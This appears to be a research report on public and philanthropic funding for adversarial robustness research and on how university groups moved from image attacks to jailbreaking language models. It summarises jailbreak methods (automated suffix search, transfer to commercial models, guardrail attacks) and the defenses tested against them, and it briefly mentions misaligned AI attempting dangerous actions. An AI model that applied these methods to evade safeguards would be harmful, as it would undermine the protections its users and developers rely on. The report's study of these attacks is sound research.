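NSF lost 18.3% of its staff between September 2024 and October 2025 and plans to cut its calls for proposals from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). It has since issued a dozen broad calls worth $1.5 billion, with computing systems among the subjects, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. In the statement *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting head, Stone (2026), describes this consolidation as a way to manage NSF's grants as a portfolio.

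Broad calls help robustness groups by making a program as specific as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which banned work about attackers, less likely. But they also make it less likely that a call will set money aside for adversarial robustness, which must then compete with everything else in computing.

In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed changes to the rules for managing federal grants, and NSF planned to adopt them. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF dropped that plan in November, at least for now.

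## European and British public programs

The European Union, France and Germany all started AI security programs after GARD began, and all three continued to work on robustness after language models became prominent. Part of the reason may be certification, in which a manufacturer proves to a regulator or another outside body that a product is safe. A carmaker, for example, has to prove that its cameras can read road signs, even if researchers are now more interested in chatbots. The main British program, which began in 2025, deals with AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes and is not intended to support certification.

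### ELSA

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a network of universities, research institutes and companies. It started in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the EU had chosen the subject with earlier systems in mind. The EU wanted "standardized ways of quantifying robustness of AI", according to the call's entry in its research database, CORDIS (*European Network of AI Excellence Centres*). The EU put research first but also expected the network to contribute to standards and certification.

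The EU gave ELSA €7.4 million, according to *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, a funding record on Finland's Research.fi. Nearly half went to CISPA, the German cybersecurity research center that coordinates the network. CISPA's share presumably includes money it passed on, such as the €60,000 that each of twelve small companies received. The universities of Cagliari and Genoa each got €143,750, or about €48,000 a year over the three years first planned, perhaps enough for each to fund one or two doctoral students. Oxford, ETH Zurich and the other British and Swiss members took part without money from this grant.

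ELSA could bring robustness groups together, but few could have funded their work from it alone. ELSA's topic had an indicative budget of €9 million, while the EU had €36 million for a related topic that included "verifiable robustness". Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU technology funding, counted two proposals for ELSA's topic and 38 for the larger one.

CORDIS lists "robustness guarantees and certification" as one of ELSA's three main research problems and self-driving cars as one of its six areas of application. In the first 18 months, the robustness researchers kept to their plan, working on certified methods and on attacks against a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. A car might hand control to the driver whenever its vision model is unsure, and an attacker who makes the model confident in a wrong answer defeats that safeguard. ELSA's privacy researchers changed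 their plans more, adding foundation models because the wider field had changed, according to the project's first report, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*.

Some of the robustness work dealt with malware detection rather than images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adapts a method that Levine and Feizi had used against adversarial patches. Like their *Deep Partition Aggregation*, it takes a majority vote, but each vote comes from a separate chunk of a program file, so an attacker who overwrites a few chunks can change only a few votes.

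ELSA's members had published more than 200 papers by April 2026, according to a presentation of the network's results (ELSA, 2026). That comes to about €37,000 of the grant per paper, so other funders must have paid for much of the research. The malware paper, for example, lists five other funding sources.

ELSA's selection of its papers suggests that its researchers took up language models while continuing to work on older subjects. The selection includes a 2025 method for certifying which pixels a model relied on, a 2026 study of adversarial training under attacks on uncertainty, and data from a 2024 contest in which teams tried to extract secrets that other teams had told a language model to protect. Florian Tramèr, whose 2020 study got past thirteen image defenses, was one of the contest paper's many co-authors.

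The EU extended ELSA to August 2026 after its members asked for at least one more year, according to the Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025). The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* lists the later end date with the same budget, so the extension seems to have added no funding.

ELLIOT, a project that ELSA counts among its offshoots, is about foundation models that handle several kinds of data. In March 2026, the EU opened a €21.2 million call for AI models that can withstand attacks such as data poisoning. It expected projects of €3 million to €4 million each, so it could fund five to seven, according to NKCS's *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), a German guide for applicants. Under this call, nonprofit bodies such as universities can recover all their costs,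 and companies can recover 70%. The call is for "innovation actions", the EU's term for work closer to a finished product than ELSA's, so it may suit companies better than doctoral students.

### Confiance.ai

France's Confiance.ai had much stronger links to industry. Its founding members included Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and the car-parts maker Valeo, according to *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) by IRT SystemX, the French technology research institute that led the program. ActuIA, a French news outlet on AI, lists cars, aircraft, energy and defense among the first industries the program was meant to serve. Confiance.ai grew out of a national "Grand Challenge" on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. It ran from 2021 to September 2024 on a planned budget of €45 million, about six times ELSA's grant.

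These companies needed a way to show that a system containing a neural network was safe enough to put in a vehicle. One method the program adopted was the assurance case, which other industries already used. To build one, engineers start with a property the system must have and break it into smaller claims that are easier to demonstrate, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI project deploying AI in the service of critical systems*.

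Suppose the property is that a car always stops at stop signs. The engineers might need to show that the camera works in heavy rain, that the training photographs include the signs of every country where the car is sold, and that the model still recognizes a sign with stickers on it. They then look for evidence for each claim. They can run tests or check records for the first two. The third is harder to support because, as in GARD, they can't test against attacks nobody has thought of yet. An assurance case does not remove that difficulty, but it makes the gap in the evidence easy to see.

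The example also suggests that certification may sustain robustness research without making it a priority, because resistance to attack is one claim among many and manufacturers will usually worry more about ordinary conditions such as rain. Confiance.ai's published totals do not separate work on deliberate attacks from work on noise, bad weather or worn sensors, so its €45 million cannot be counted as funding for adversarial robustness.

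According to CEA-List, a French public research institute, Confiance.ai finished with 25 industrial and 17 academic partners. They published 120 documents and made more than 60 pieces of software available, about 30 of them developed during the program. The academic side seems to have been fairly small. The program took on nine doctoral projects and four postdoctoral researchers in its first year, according to ActuIA. Later recruitment must have added more, but much of the budget probably paid for engineering.

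ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* reports that the partners decided to keep investing together after the program ended, to maintain the results, do further research and take the methods to the rest of Europe. IRT SystemX (2025) still listed robustness and uncertainty measurement among the things it builds into critical systems, and gave compliance with the EU's AI Act as one reason companies need this work. This is the best evidence that regulation sustains interest in robustness, although it does not show how much funding resulted.

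### Germany's knockout competition

Germany's Cyberagentur, which the defense and interior ministries set up in 2020, funds high-risk research much as DARPA does. In spring 2023 it invited bids for Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML), a five-year program. To explain the need, the agency cited a traffic sign with inconspicuous changes and a chatbot misled by prompt injection, and it called the chatbot problem a "current discussion" (Cyberagentur, 2023). RSML therefore included language models alongside vision from the beginning.

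Cyberagentur wanted to find out "whether, how and to what extent" researchers could demonstrate security and robustness, according to its tender notice, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML)*. The agency acknowledges on its program web page, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)*, that the goals may prove unattainable. This is more cautious than GARD's goal of recovering 95% of lost accuracy within four years, and the record of broken defenses supports the caution.

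RSML is a knockout competition. Eleven teams submitted short proposals, and a jury that included Germany's cybersecurity office and the armed forces chose five, according to Cyberagentur's *Competition for secure machine learning enters phase 2*. After another six months of planning, three teams went on to do the research. The agency can drop more teams after each phase, and only one will reach the final phase. Cyberagentur says it allotted €25 million to phases 2 to 5. If all three teams last that long, each could receive up to about €8 million.

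The funding is generous, but each team is a consortium that has to divide it. The design is also awkward for universities that support doctoral students, because a team can lose its place after a year. Cyberagentur does not name the consortia in its announcements of phases 2, 3 and 4, so the universities' share of the work is hard to judge.

The third phase, from December 2024 to November 2025, focused on securing training data for language models and image classifiers. One team developed measures and tools for building secure systems, another worked on AI agents that alternately attack and defend a system, and the third worked on a framework for checking a system as a whole. Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* reports that the agency judged the phase a success and kept all three teams, but gives no test scores. The teams have since moved on to protecting the training process against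 attacks such as poisoning.

RSML's users are mainly security organizations, and the agency mentions drone reconnaissance among the applications. RSML requires proof that a system is secure, but that proof is for the state, so RSML is closer to GARD than to Confiance.ai.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. AISI had no earlier vision program to continue or close. One of its first grant programs gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, for a maximum of £4 million. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the projects' purpose as protecting systems that society depends on, such as financial markets, healthcare and transport, as AI spreads into them.

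AISI's larger program is the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems do what people intend. AISI launched it on July 30, 2025 with more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 20, 2026, when AISI awarded the first grants, the fund had grown to £27 million. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The Alignment Project says the first round used the whole £27 million, which would make the average grant about £450,000. It expected to reopen applications in summer 2026.

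Only part of the fund is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also back it. As in AI Forge, companies are therefore involved in research on the faults of their own products.

The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to "risks from misaligned AI systems" and sets two problems. The first is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions "even when they may attempt to carry out such actions", and the second is to design systems that never attempt them. A sticker put on a stop sign to fool a car's vision model fits neither problem, because the person who put it there has the harmful aim and the model is not attempting anything dangerous.

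The first problem requires researchers to treat the AI system as an opponent and look for ways around their own safeguards. Someone who had spent years attacking image classifiers would still have useful skills for this work, but would have to apply them to a different kind of system. If the fund supports a former vision researcher, that is evidence that the researcher has changed subjects.

The Alignment Project shows what one public funder, AISI, chose to support when it started a new program in 2025. It is weaker evidence about public funders in general, because the British government had created AISI to deal with the most advanced AI systems. Germany's Cyberagentur also started its program after ChatGPT's release, but still included images.

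### Did certification keep vision research funded for longer?

The three European programs continued after GARD's planned research ended in November 2023, and two of them had certification or standards among their aims.

| Program | Dates | Amount | Role of certification | Attacks on image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | December 2019 to November 2023 (planned research) | $10 million to $17 million in the full years with known requests | None | Main subject |
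| Confiance.ai | 2021 to September 2024 | €45 million | Central | Possible part of wider work on robustness |
| ELSA | September 2022 to August 2026 | €7.4 million | Secondary aim | One subject among several |
| RSML | 2023 to about 2028 | €25 million for phases 2 to 5 | Proof of security for government users | Included, along with language models |
| Alignment Project | Since 2025 | £27 million, partly private | None | Outside its scope |

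Confiance.ai ended ten months after GARD's planned research, and ELSA ended two years and nine months after it, but both also started later. All three programs ran for about four years, though ELSA needed an extension to do so. Their length is therefore no evidence that certification made funding last.

Later events are a little more favorable to the idea. Confiance.ai's partners kept working on robustness, and the AI Act gave them a reason to. Yet something similar happened in the United States without industrial certification. The Pentagon kept GARD's testing tools because it has to decide which AI systems to trust, and DARPA started SABER to attack such systems in the field. An organization that must approve a system wants tests and evidence, and it can get much of this from engineers and contractors, so university groups that invent new defenses may gain little from that demand.

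The effect of certification is also hard to separate from the effect of the kind of company involved. Renault and Valeo would have wanted reliable cameras even if no regulator had asked for proof. A fair test would need annual spending on vision robustness in several countries, including programs that started together and differed mainly in their connection to certification. The published budgets don't break spending down that way, and four European and British programs with different sponsors and start dates are too few to make up for the missing data.

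Several funders have supported adversarial robustness research without certification. The University of Würzburg's *Machine Learning* (2024) describes a German basic-research project, run with the Technical University of Munich, that uses geometry to make neural networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. Researchers at Tübingen credited the German Research Foundation's "Robust Vision" center and IARPA in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). In the United States, NSF's robustness grant to Xiaorui Liu runs until 2030, after all the European programs are due to end.

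## What university robustness groups did next

By February 2024, at least eight university groups that had received robustness funding from GARD or Open Philanthropy had published on the security of language models. Seven had done so by November 2023, when GARD's research was due to end. The groups reused many of their methods from robustness research. Judging by the acknowledgments in five of the papers, they relied mainly on grants they had applied for before ChatGPT existed.

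Four of the groups worked on GARD: Tom Goldstein's and Soheil Feizi's at Maryland, Somesh Jha's at Wisconsin–Madison and, apparently, Polo Chau's at Georgia Tech, Intel's partner in the program. The other four had robustness grants from Open Philanthropy: Zico Kolter's at Carnegie Mellon, David Wagner's at Berkeley, Ludwig Schmidt's at Washington and Chaowei Xiao's, then at Arizona State. All eight groups took up language models, so they can show when such groups did so and who paid for the work, but not what share of robustness researchers did not make the change.

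### From pixels to words

An attack on an image follows the gradient, changing each pixel a little at a time. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, largely blame this for the failure of earlier automatic attacks. Until then, people had mostly made jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios that got the model to break its rules.

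One way around the problem was to keep using images. Some language models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture's pixels gradually, as before. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) write in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that these models first made computed attacks on language models possible. One of the early studies was *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, which Schmidt wrote with Nicholas Carlini and others in June 2023. They could not find reliable text-only attacks by automatic search.

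Goldstein's group had already tried another approach in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (February 2023). A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers. The method adjusts these numbers gradually, as if they were pixels, and at each step checks the result against the nearest real tokens. The group mainly wanted short, effective prompts for image generators and text classifiers. Much like adversarial images, the prompts transferred between models. Prompts found on a small model raised the accuracy of one about nine times larger from 58.7% to 72.4% in judging whether a text was positive or negative.

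The group also noticed a security problem. Midjourney, an image generator, had banned a word to stop users from copying a famous photograph, but the method found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without that word. Zou and colleagues tried the same method on a chatbot and never got the exact answer they were aiming for.

Their own method succeeded by relying less on the gradient. It searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model begin by agreeing instead of refusing. If the string has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 30,000, there are about 600,000 ways to change a single token, far too many to test at every step. The method uses the gradient to estimate roughly which changes would help, tests a random sample of the promising ones on the model itself, keeps the best and repeats the process.

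The method used by Zou and colleagues was almost the same as an earlier one, AutoPrompt, except that it considered changes at every position in the string at once. AutoPrompt chose one position in advance and considered changes only there. The newer method's success rate at producing an exact target answer was 88%, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

They also borrowed the transfer attack, computing strings on freely available models and then trying them on commercial ones. The strings worked in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. One of the freely available models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may partly explain the higher rates on the GPT models. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer especially well between a model and an imitation of it.

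Attacks take far more computation on text than on images. An image attack can succeed after a single gradient computation, while Jain and colleagues estimated that Zou and colleagues' attack on text takes 513,000 runs of a model. This difference largely determined how well the old defenses worked on text.

### The old defenses on new models

Jain and colleagues, including Goldstein, tested at least one of each main kind of image defense on language models. They called these defenses baselines rather than new inventions.

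Detection worked much better on text than on images. The computed strings looked like gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is caught practically all of them. When the researchers tried to make the strings look natural as well, the attack became much less effective. Their best compromise got 32% of its strings past a stricter version of the filter, whereas an attacker working with images would expect to achieve both aims easily. The filter's main fault was rejecting nearly one in ten ordinary requests.

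A second defense had another model paraphrase each request, on the theory that the paraphrase would leave out the gibberish string. This cut the attack's success rate on one model from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On another model the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, but that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the attack. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%. An attacker who knew the paraphrasing model could also make it repeat the string word for word.

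The researchers tried adversarial training, the most successful defense for images. Computing new attacks during training would have taken too much computing power, so they used harmful prompts that people had written. The computed attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

These results reflect the attacks of 2023 as much as the defenses. Jain and colleagues thought that better methods of searching over text could soon make language models as hard to defend as image classifiers. They also argued that a defense might be useful even if it only made attacks take much more computation, especially when the attacker cannot see how it works.

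Feizi applied the idea of a guarantee to language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes a defense called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defense makes shortened copies, removing the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a set limit, and runs a filter on each. If the limit is at least five, one copy is the original harmful request. If the filter recognizes that copy as harmful, the defense blocks the request, whichever five tokens the attacker added.

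The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 recognized 92% of 520 such requests, and a smaller one trained for the purpose recognized all 120 in its test. As in Levine and Feizi's defense against poisoned data, the proof works by limiting what the attacker can affect.

The defense needs far more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens through the request. For a 20-token text, it has to check seven copies if up to six extra tokens are at the end, but 60,460 if they could be anywhere. Checking for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per request. A faster version that checked a random 30% of the copies caught over 90% of attacks that added tokens at the end, but it offered no guarantee.

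A larger drawback is that the proof covers only added tokens. It does not cover an attacker who rewords the whole request, just as a guarantee about tiny pixel changes does not cover a visible sticker. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* leaves rewording to later research.

Chau's group and Intel tested a simpler defense in *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023), which used a second language model to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. When GPT-3.5 both wrote and checked the answers, about 99% of the classifications were correct. Llama 2 classified about 77% of answers correctly when the prompt asked about harm before presenting the answer, and 94.6% when it asked afterward. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged over 40% of harmless answers, including one on how to open a spreadsheet.

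The evidence for this defense is thin. Phute and colleagues tested it on only 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model, and they could not get Zou and colleagues' attack to work. They also did not try to make the first model write an answer that would fool the second. *PRP* (2024), which Jha co-wrote, describes an attack on guardrails of this general kind. Within six months, one group with ties to GARD had published a defense and another an attack on the same idea, much as had happened with images.

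### Whether the new problems are harder

Some of the people best known for breaking image defenses, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, think the move has made progress less likely. Their paper *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that researchers had made slow progress even on small changes to images and then moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and measure.

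An image attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, but judging a jailbreak requires deciding whether the answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model, which may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and which an attacker can sometimes fool. The attacker also has more freedom, and in some studies can retrain the model as well as type anything into it. Allowing retraining would make no sense for an image classifier, because anyone could retrain it to give wrong labels.

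Researchers used to find the strongest attacks on image models by automatic search. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find the strongest attacks on language models by hand, through role-playing or by steering the model over several exchanges. Defenders therefore cannot generate the worst cases automatically and train against them. Tramèr had concluded in 2020 that no automatic procedure could replace an attack designed for a specific defense. With language models, automation often helps little even after someone has designed the attack.

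Measurement is especially difficult for universities. Companies change their models without announcing it, so a result from March may be impossible to repeat in June. A proper study of poisoning requires training the same model with and without the bad data, and a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues also consider objections to their view. One is that limits on pixel changes were always a simplification, and the field may look less tidy now because it has started on the real problem. Another is that a language model might be easier to protect, since it only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent questions. A third is that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this is true of typical attacks, but that the best ones still succeed.

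That reply is right about guarantees but undervalues the improvement. If an attack that took a minute now takes an expert a week, many attackers will give up, and AI Forge has adopted this standard. The better part of the argument is Rando and colleagues' advice that a paper should either demonstrate a practical danger or study a small, exact problem, and be clear about which it is doing. Erase-and-check, which assumes an unrealistic attacker but makes a claim anyone can verify, is a fair example of the second kind.

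### Who stayed with images

Some groups kept working on images after they took up language models. Jha's study of classifiers that can decline to answer came out in 2023, less than 14 months before *PRP*. GARD was still funding a study of physical attacks on vision systems in 2024.

Researchers were also still publishing proofs about adversarial patches in late 2026. *MRCert* (2026) is about certifying predictions on images that may contain a patch, and it cites several recent rival methods, including PatchCURE, CrossCert and HiCert. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) replaces an exact calculation that would take too long with a looser but feasible one. Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt, both later funded by Open Philanthropy, had applied the same general technique to adversarial examples in 2018. Steinhardt had turned to other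 work by July 2023, when he was co-writing "Jailbroken", a study of why safety training fails.

Matthias Hein at Tübingen may have stayed with vision, but his former collaborator Francesco Croce brought the field's practices to language models. Open Philanthropy supported the robustness work of Hein's group for three years, and Hein and Croce had developed AutoAttack, the standard set of image attacks. Croce later co-wrote, without Hein, a 2024 study that jailbroke leading language models with simple adaptive attacks. He and Tramèr also helped create JailbreakBench, a public test for jailbreaks.

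Rando and colleagues say that the field has shifted to language models, but they give no publication counts. A useful count would have to be a share of all machine-learning papers. If researchers published 1,000 papers a year on image robustness while the whole field grew from 50,000 papers to 100,000, the subject's share would halve from 2% to 1% even though nobody had left it. Search terms would also be hard to choose, because "jailbreak" was rarely used in this sense before 2022 and "robustness" covers much more than attacks. Without publication counts, it is unclear whether research on images has shrunk or just stopped growing.

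### When the groups moved

The remaining two groups turned to language models in the autumn of 2023. Xiao's group published AutoDAN, a method for generating jailbreaks that read like ordinary text, and Wagner's group published *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* The table lists all eight groups by date. Some may have published on the subject earlier, which would strengthen the case that they turned to it before GARD ended.

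| Group | Robustness funder | Earlier robustness work | Early work on language models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein, Maryland | GARD | Adversarial training for images | *Hard Prompts Made Easy* | February 2023 |
| Schmidt, Washington | Open Philanthropy | Madry's version of adversarial training | "Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?" | June 2023 |
| Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | Open Philanthropy | Randomized smoothing | Zou and colleagues | July 2023 |
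| Chau, Georgia Tech | GARD (apparently) | Physical attacks on object detectors | Phute and colleagues | August 2023 |
| Feizi, Maryland | GARD | Guarantees against poisoned data | *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* | September 2023 |
| Xiao, Arizona State | Open Philanthropy | Attacks that shift parts of an image | AutoDAN | October 2023 |
| Wagner, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | Breaking image defenses | *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* | November 2023 |
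| Jha, Wisconsin–Madison | GARD | Classifiers that can decline to answer | *PRP* | February 2024 |

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* is a borderline case because only a short part of it is about security. If Goldstein's move dates instead from Jain and colleagues' September 2023 paper, it still came before GARD's research ended.

### Who paid for the first papers

Five of the papers name their funders in the acknowledgments. The award numbers listed there suggest when the money was awarded, because American award numbers usually contain a year. For example, the "21" in the Army award W911NF-21-1-0317 stands for fiscal 2021, and an NSF number begins with the year of the application.

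| Paper | Funders named | Years in the award numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *Hard Prompts Made Easy* | Office of Naval Research, NSF, Capital One | 2021 to 2022 |
| Zou and colleagues | DARPA with the Air Force, the Army, NSF | 2015 to 2021 |
| Phute and colleagues | DARPA | 2020 |
| *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* | GARD, NSF, the Navy, the Army, NIST, Harvard, three companies | 2019 to 2022 |
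| *PRP* | DARPA, NSF | 2018 to 2020 |

None of these dates is later than fiscal 2022, which ended two months before ChatGPT's release. The awards from companies have no dates, and the number of the DARPA agreement that funded *PRP* doesn't include one, so some of that money may be newer. But the professors must have applied for the federal grants with other purposes in mind.

GARD paid for part of the move. Feizi's paper cites the GARD solicitation by number. Phute and colleagues credit a 2020 DARPA agreement without naming a program, but Georgia Tech and Intel were GARD partners and the date fits the program. *PRP* also credits DARPA without naming GARD, and the money may well have come from Jha's award. DARPA had made text an optional subject for GARD's teams, so these papers did not necessarily break the rules. DARPA's agreement with Zou and colleagues, however, has a number dating from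 2015, four years before GARD.

Acknowledgments have serious limits as evidence. Feizi's paper names 15 sources of support but doesn't indicate whether GARD supported a student for a year or paid for a week of computing. Researchers have reason to name every grant that supported anyone involved, because funders expect credit, but they seldom thank a university for the salary of a professor whose time no grant covered. Acknowledgments also can't show what a group would have done with different money, or whether a professor was determined to study jailbreaks or was following a funder's wishes.

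### Why they moved

All eight groups changed subject within about a year of each other, and the average date was in August or September 2023 for both the four GARD groups and the other four. If the end of GARD had caused the move, the GARD groups should have changed subject around November 2023 and the others at some other time. Something that affected all the groups is a better explanation than the schedule of one program.

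Xiao's grant is even clearer evidence. It was for $200,000 over three years from August 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. He still had $180,707 when he moved to Wisconsin–Madison in early 2024, so he had spent less than a tenth of the grant when his jailbreak paper appeared in October 2023. He turned to language models while he still had money for robustness research.

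Expected funding is harder to rule out. GARD's teams had known since 2019 when their funding would end, and a professor who wants no gap between grants may have to apply a year ahead. A GARD group would have been looking for its next grant in early or mid-2023, when a paper on language models would have helped. This could have influenced when GARD groups moved to language models, but it doesn't explain why groups with other funders moved at the same time.

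New grants for work on language models mostly came too late to explain why groups began that work, and better explain why they continued. NSF and Open Philanthropy announced their joint safety program in February 2023, but it excluded work on attackers. IARPA's first round on large language models came in April 2024, followed by Open Philanthropy's $40 million request for proposals and Britain's Alignment Project in 2025, and AI Forge in 2026. Some new support did arrive in time, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where two of Zou's team worked, provided computing for their attack.

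Open Philanthropy's existing grants also made it easy for researchers to change subject. Three of the five people behind Madry's version of adversarial training received robustness grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million for Madry at MIT and $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford, and Good Ventures lists $730,000 for Schmidt. The grant descriptions do not mention images, so a professor with one of these grants could plausibly turn to chatbots without asking for new money.

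By the researchers' own account, slow progress on images was part of the reason they moved on. Jain and colleagues thought that image defenses that fail against a fully informed attacker were no longer of much value, since researchers had already learned what they could from them. Zou and colleagues observed that hardly anyone uses the best image defenses in practice, because they are slow, reduce accuracy and stop only a narrow class of attacks. But most of this was already true in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defenses, and the groups continued for another three years. Frustration probably made them willing to leave but did not determine the timing.

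Language models gave robustness groups a timely new subject. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months researchers could download fairly capable models and compute gradients on them, as the attack by Zou and colleagues required. Zou and colleagues suggested that nobody had done this before because earlier models could do little worth extracting. Attacks on chatbots also posed a greater threat than an altered photograph of a panda. Jain and colleagues began from the rapid spread of chatbots into business, where a manipulated customer-service bot might issue a refund or reveal private information.

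Many robustness researchers were probably never interested in images for their own sake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), whose authors include Carlini, Madry and Tsipras, gives reasons for studying robustness that apply to any model. One is to protect systems from real attackers. Another is that a model which beats people on ordinary tests but fails badly under attack must be making decisions very differently from people. Both reasons favored studying language models once those became the most capable and widely used systems.

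This explanation best fits the dates, but researchers' stated motives deserve some caution. A paper's introduction is partly meant to promote the work, and researchers don't say there that they chose a subject because it was fashionable or because first results would come easily. First results do come more easily in a new subject. Phute and colleagues tested a defense with a few hundred answers and no training, while a new image defense in 2023 had to compete with ten years of earlier work.

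Better jobs may also have attracted researchers, though the evidence is slight. Carlini worked with Wagner at Berkeley on image attacks, was at Google DeepMind by July 2023 and had joined Anthropic by the time *Position* appeared at ICML. Its first author, Javier Rando, also lists Anthropic as his employer, with an ETH Zurich email address. Zifan Wang, who had worked on provably robust networks with Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon, was at the Center for AI Safety when he helped write the 2023 attack. These affiliations show that employers wanted such skills, but not whether anyone chose the subject to get a job. Carlini was already well known for his work on images before chatbots were a business.
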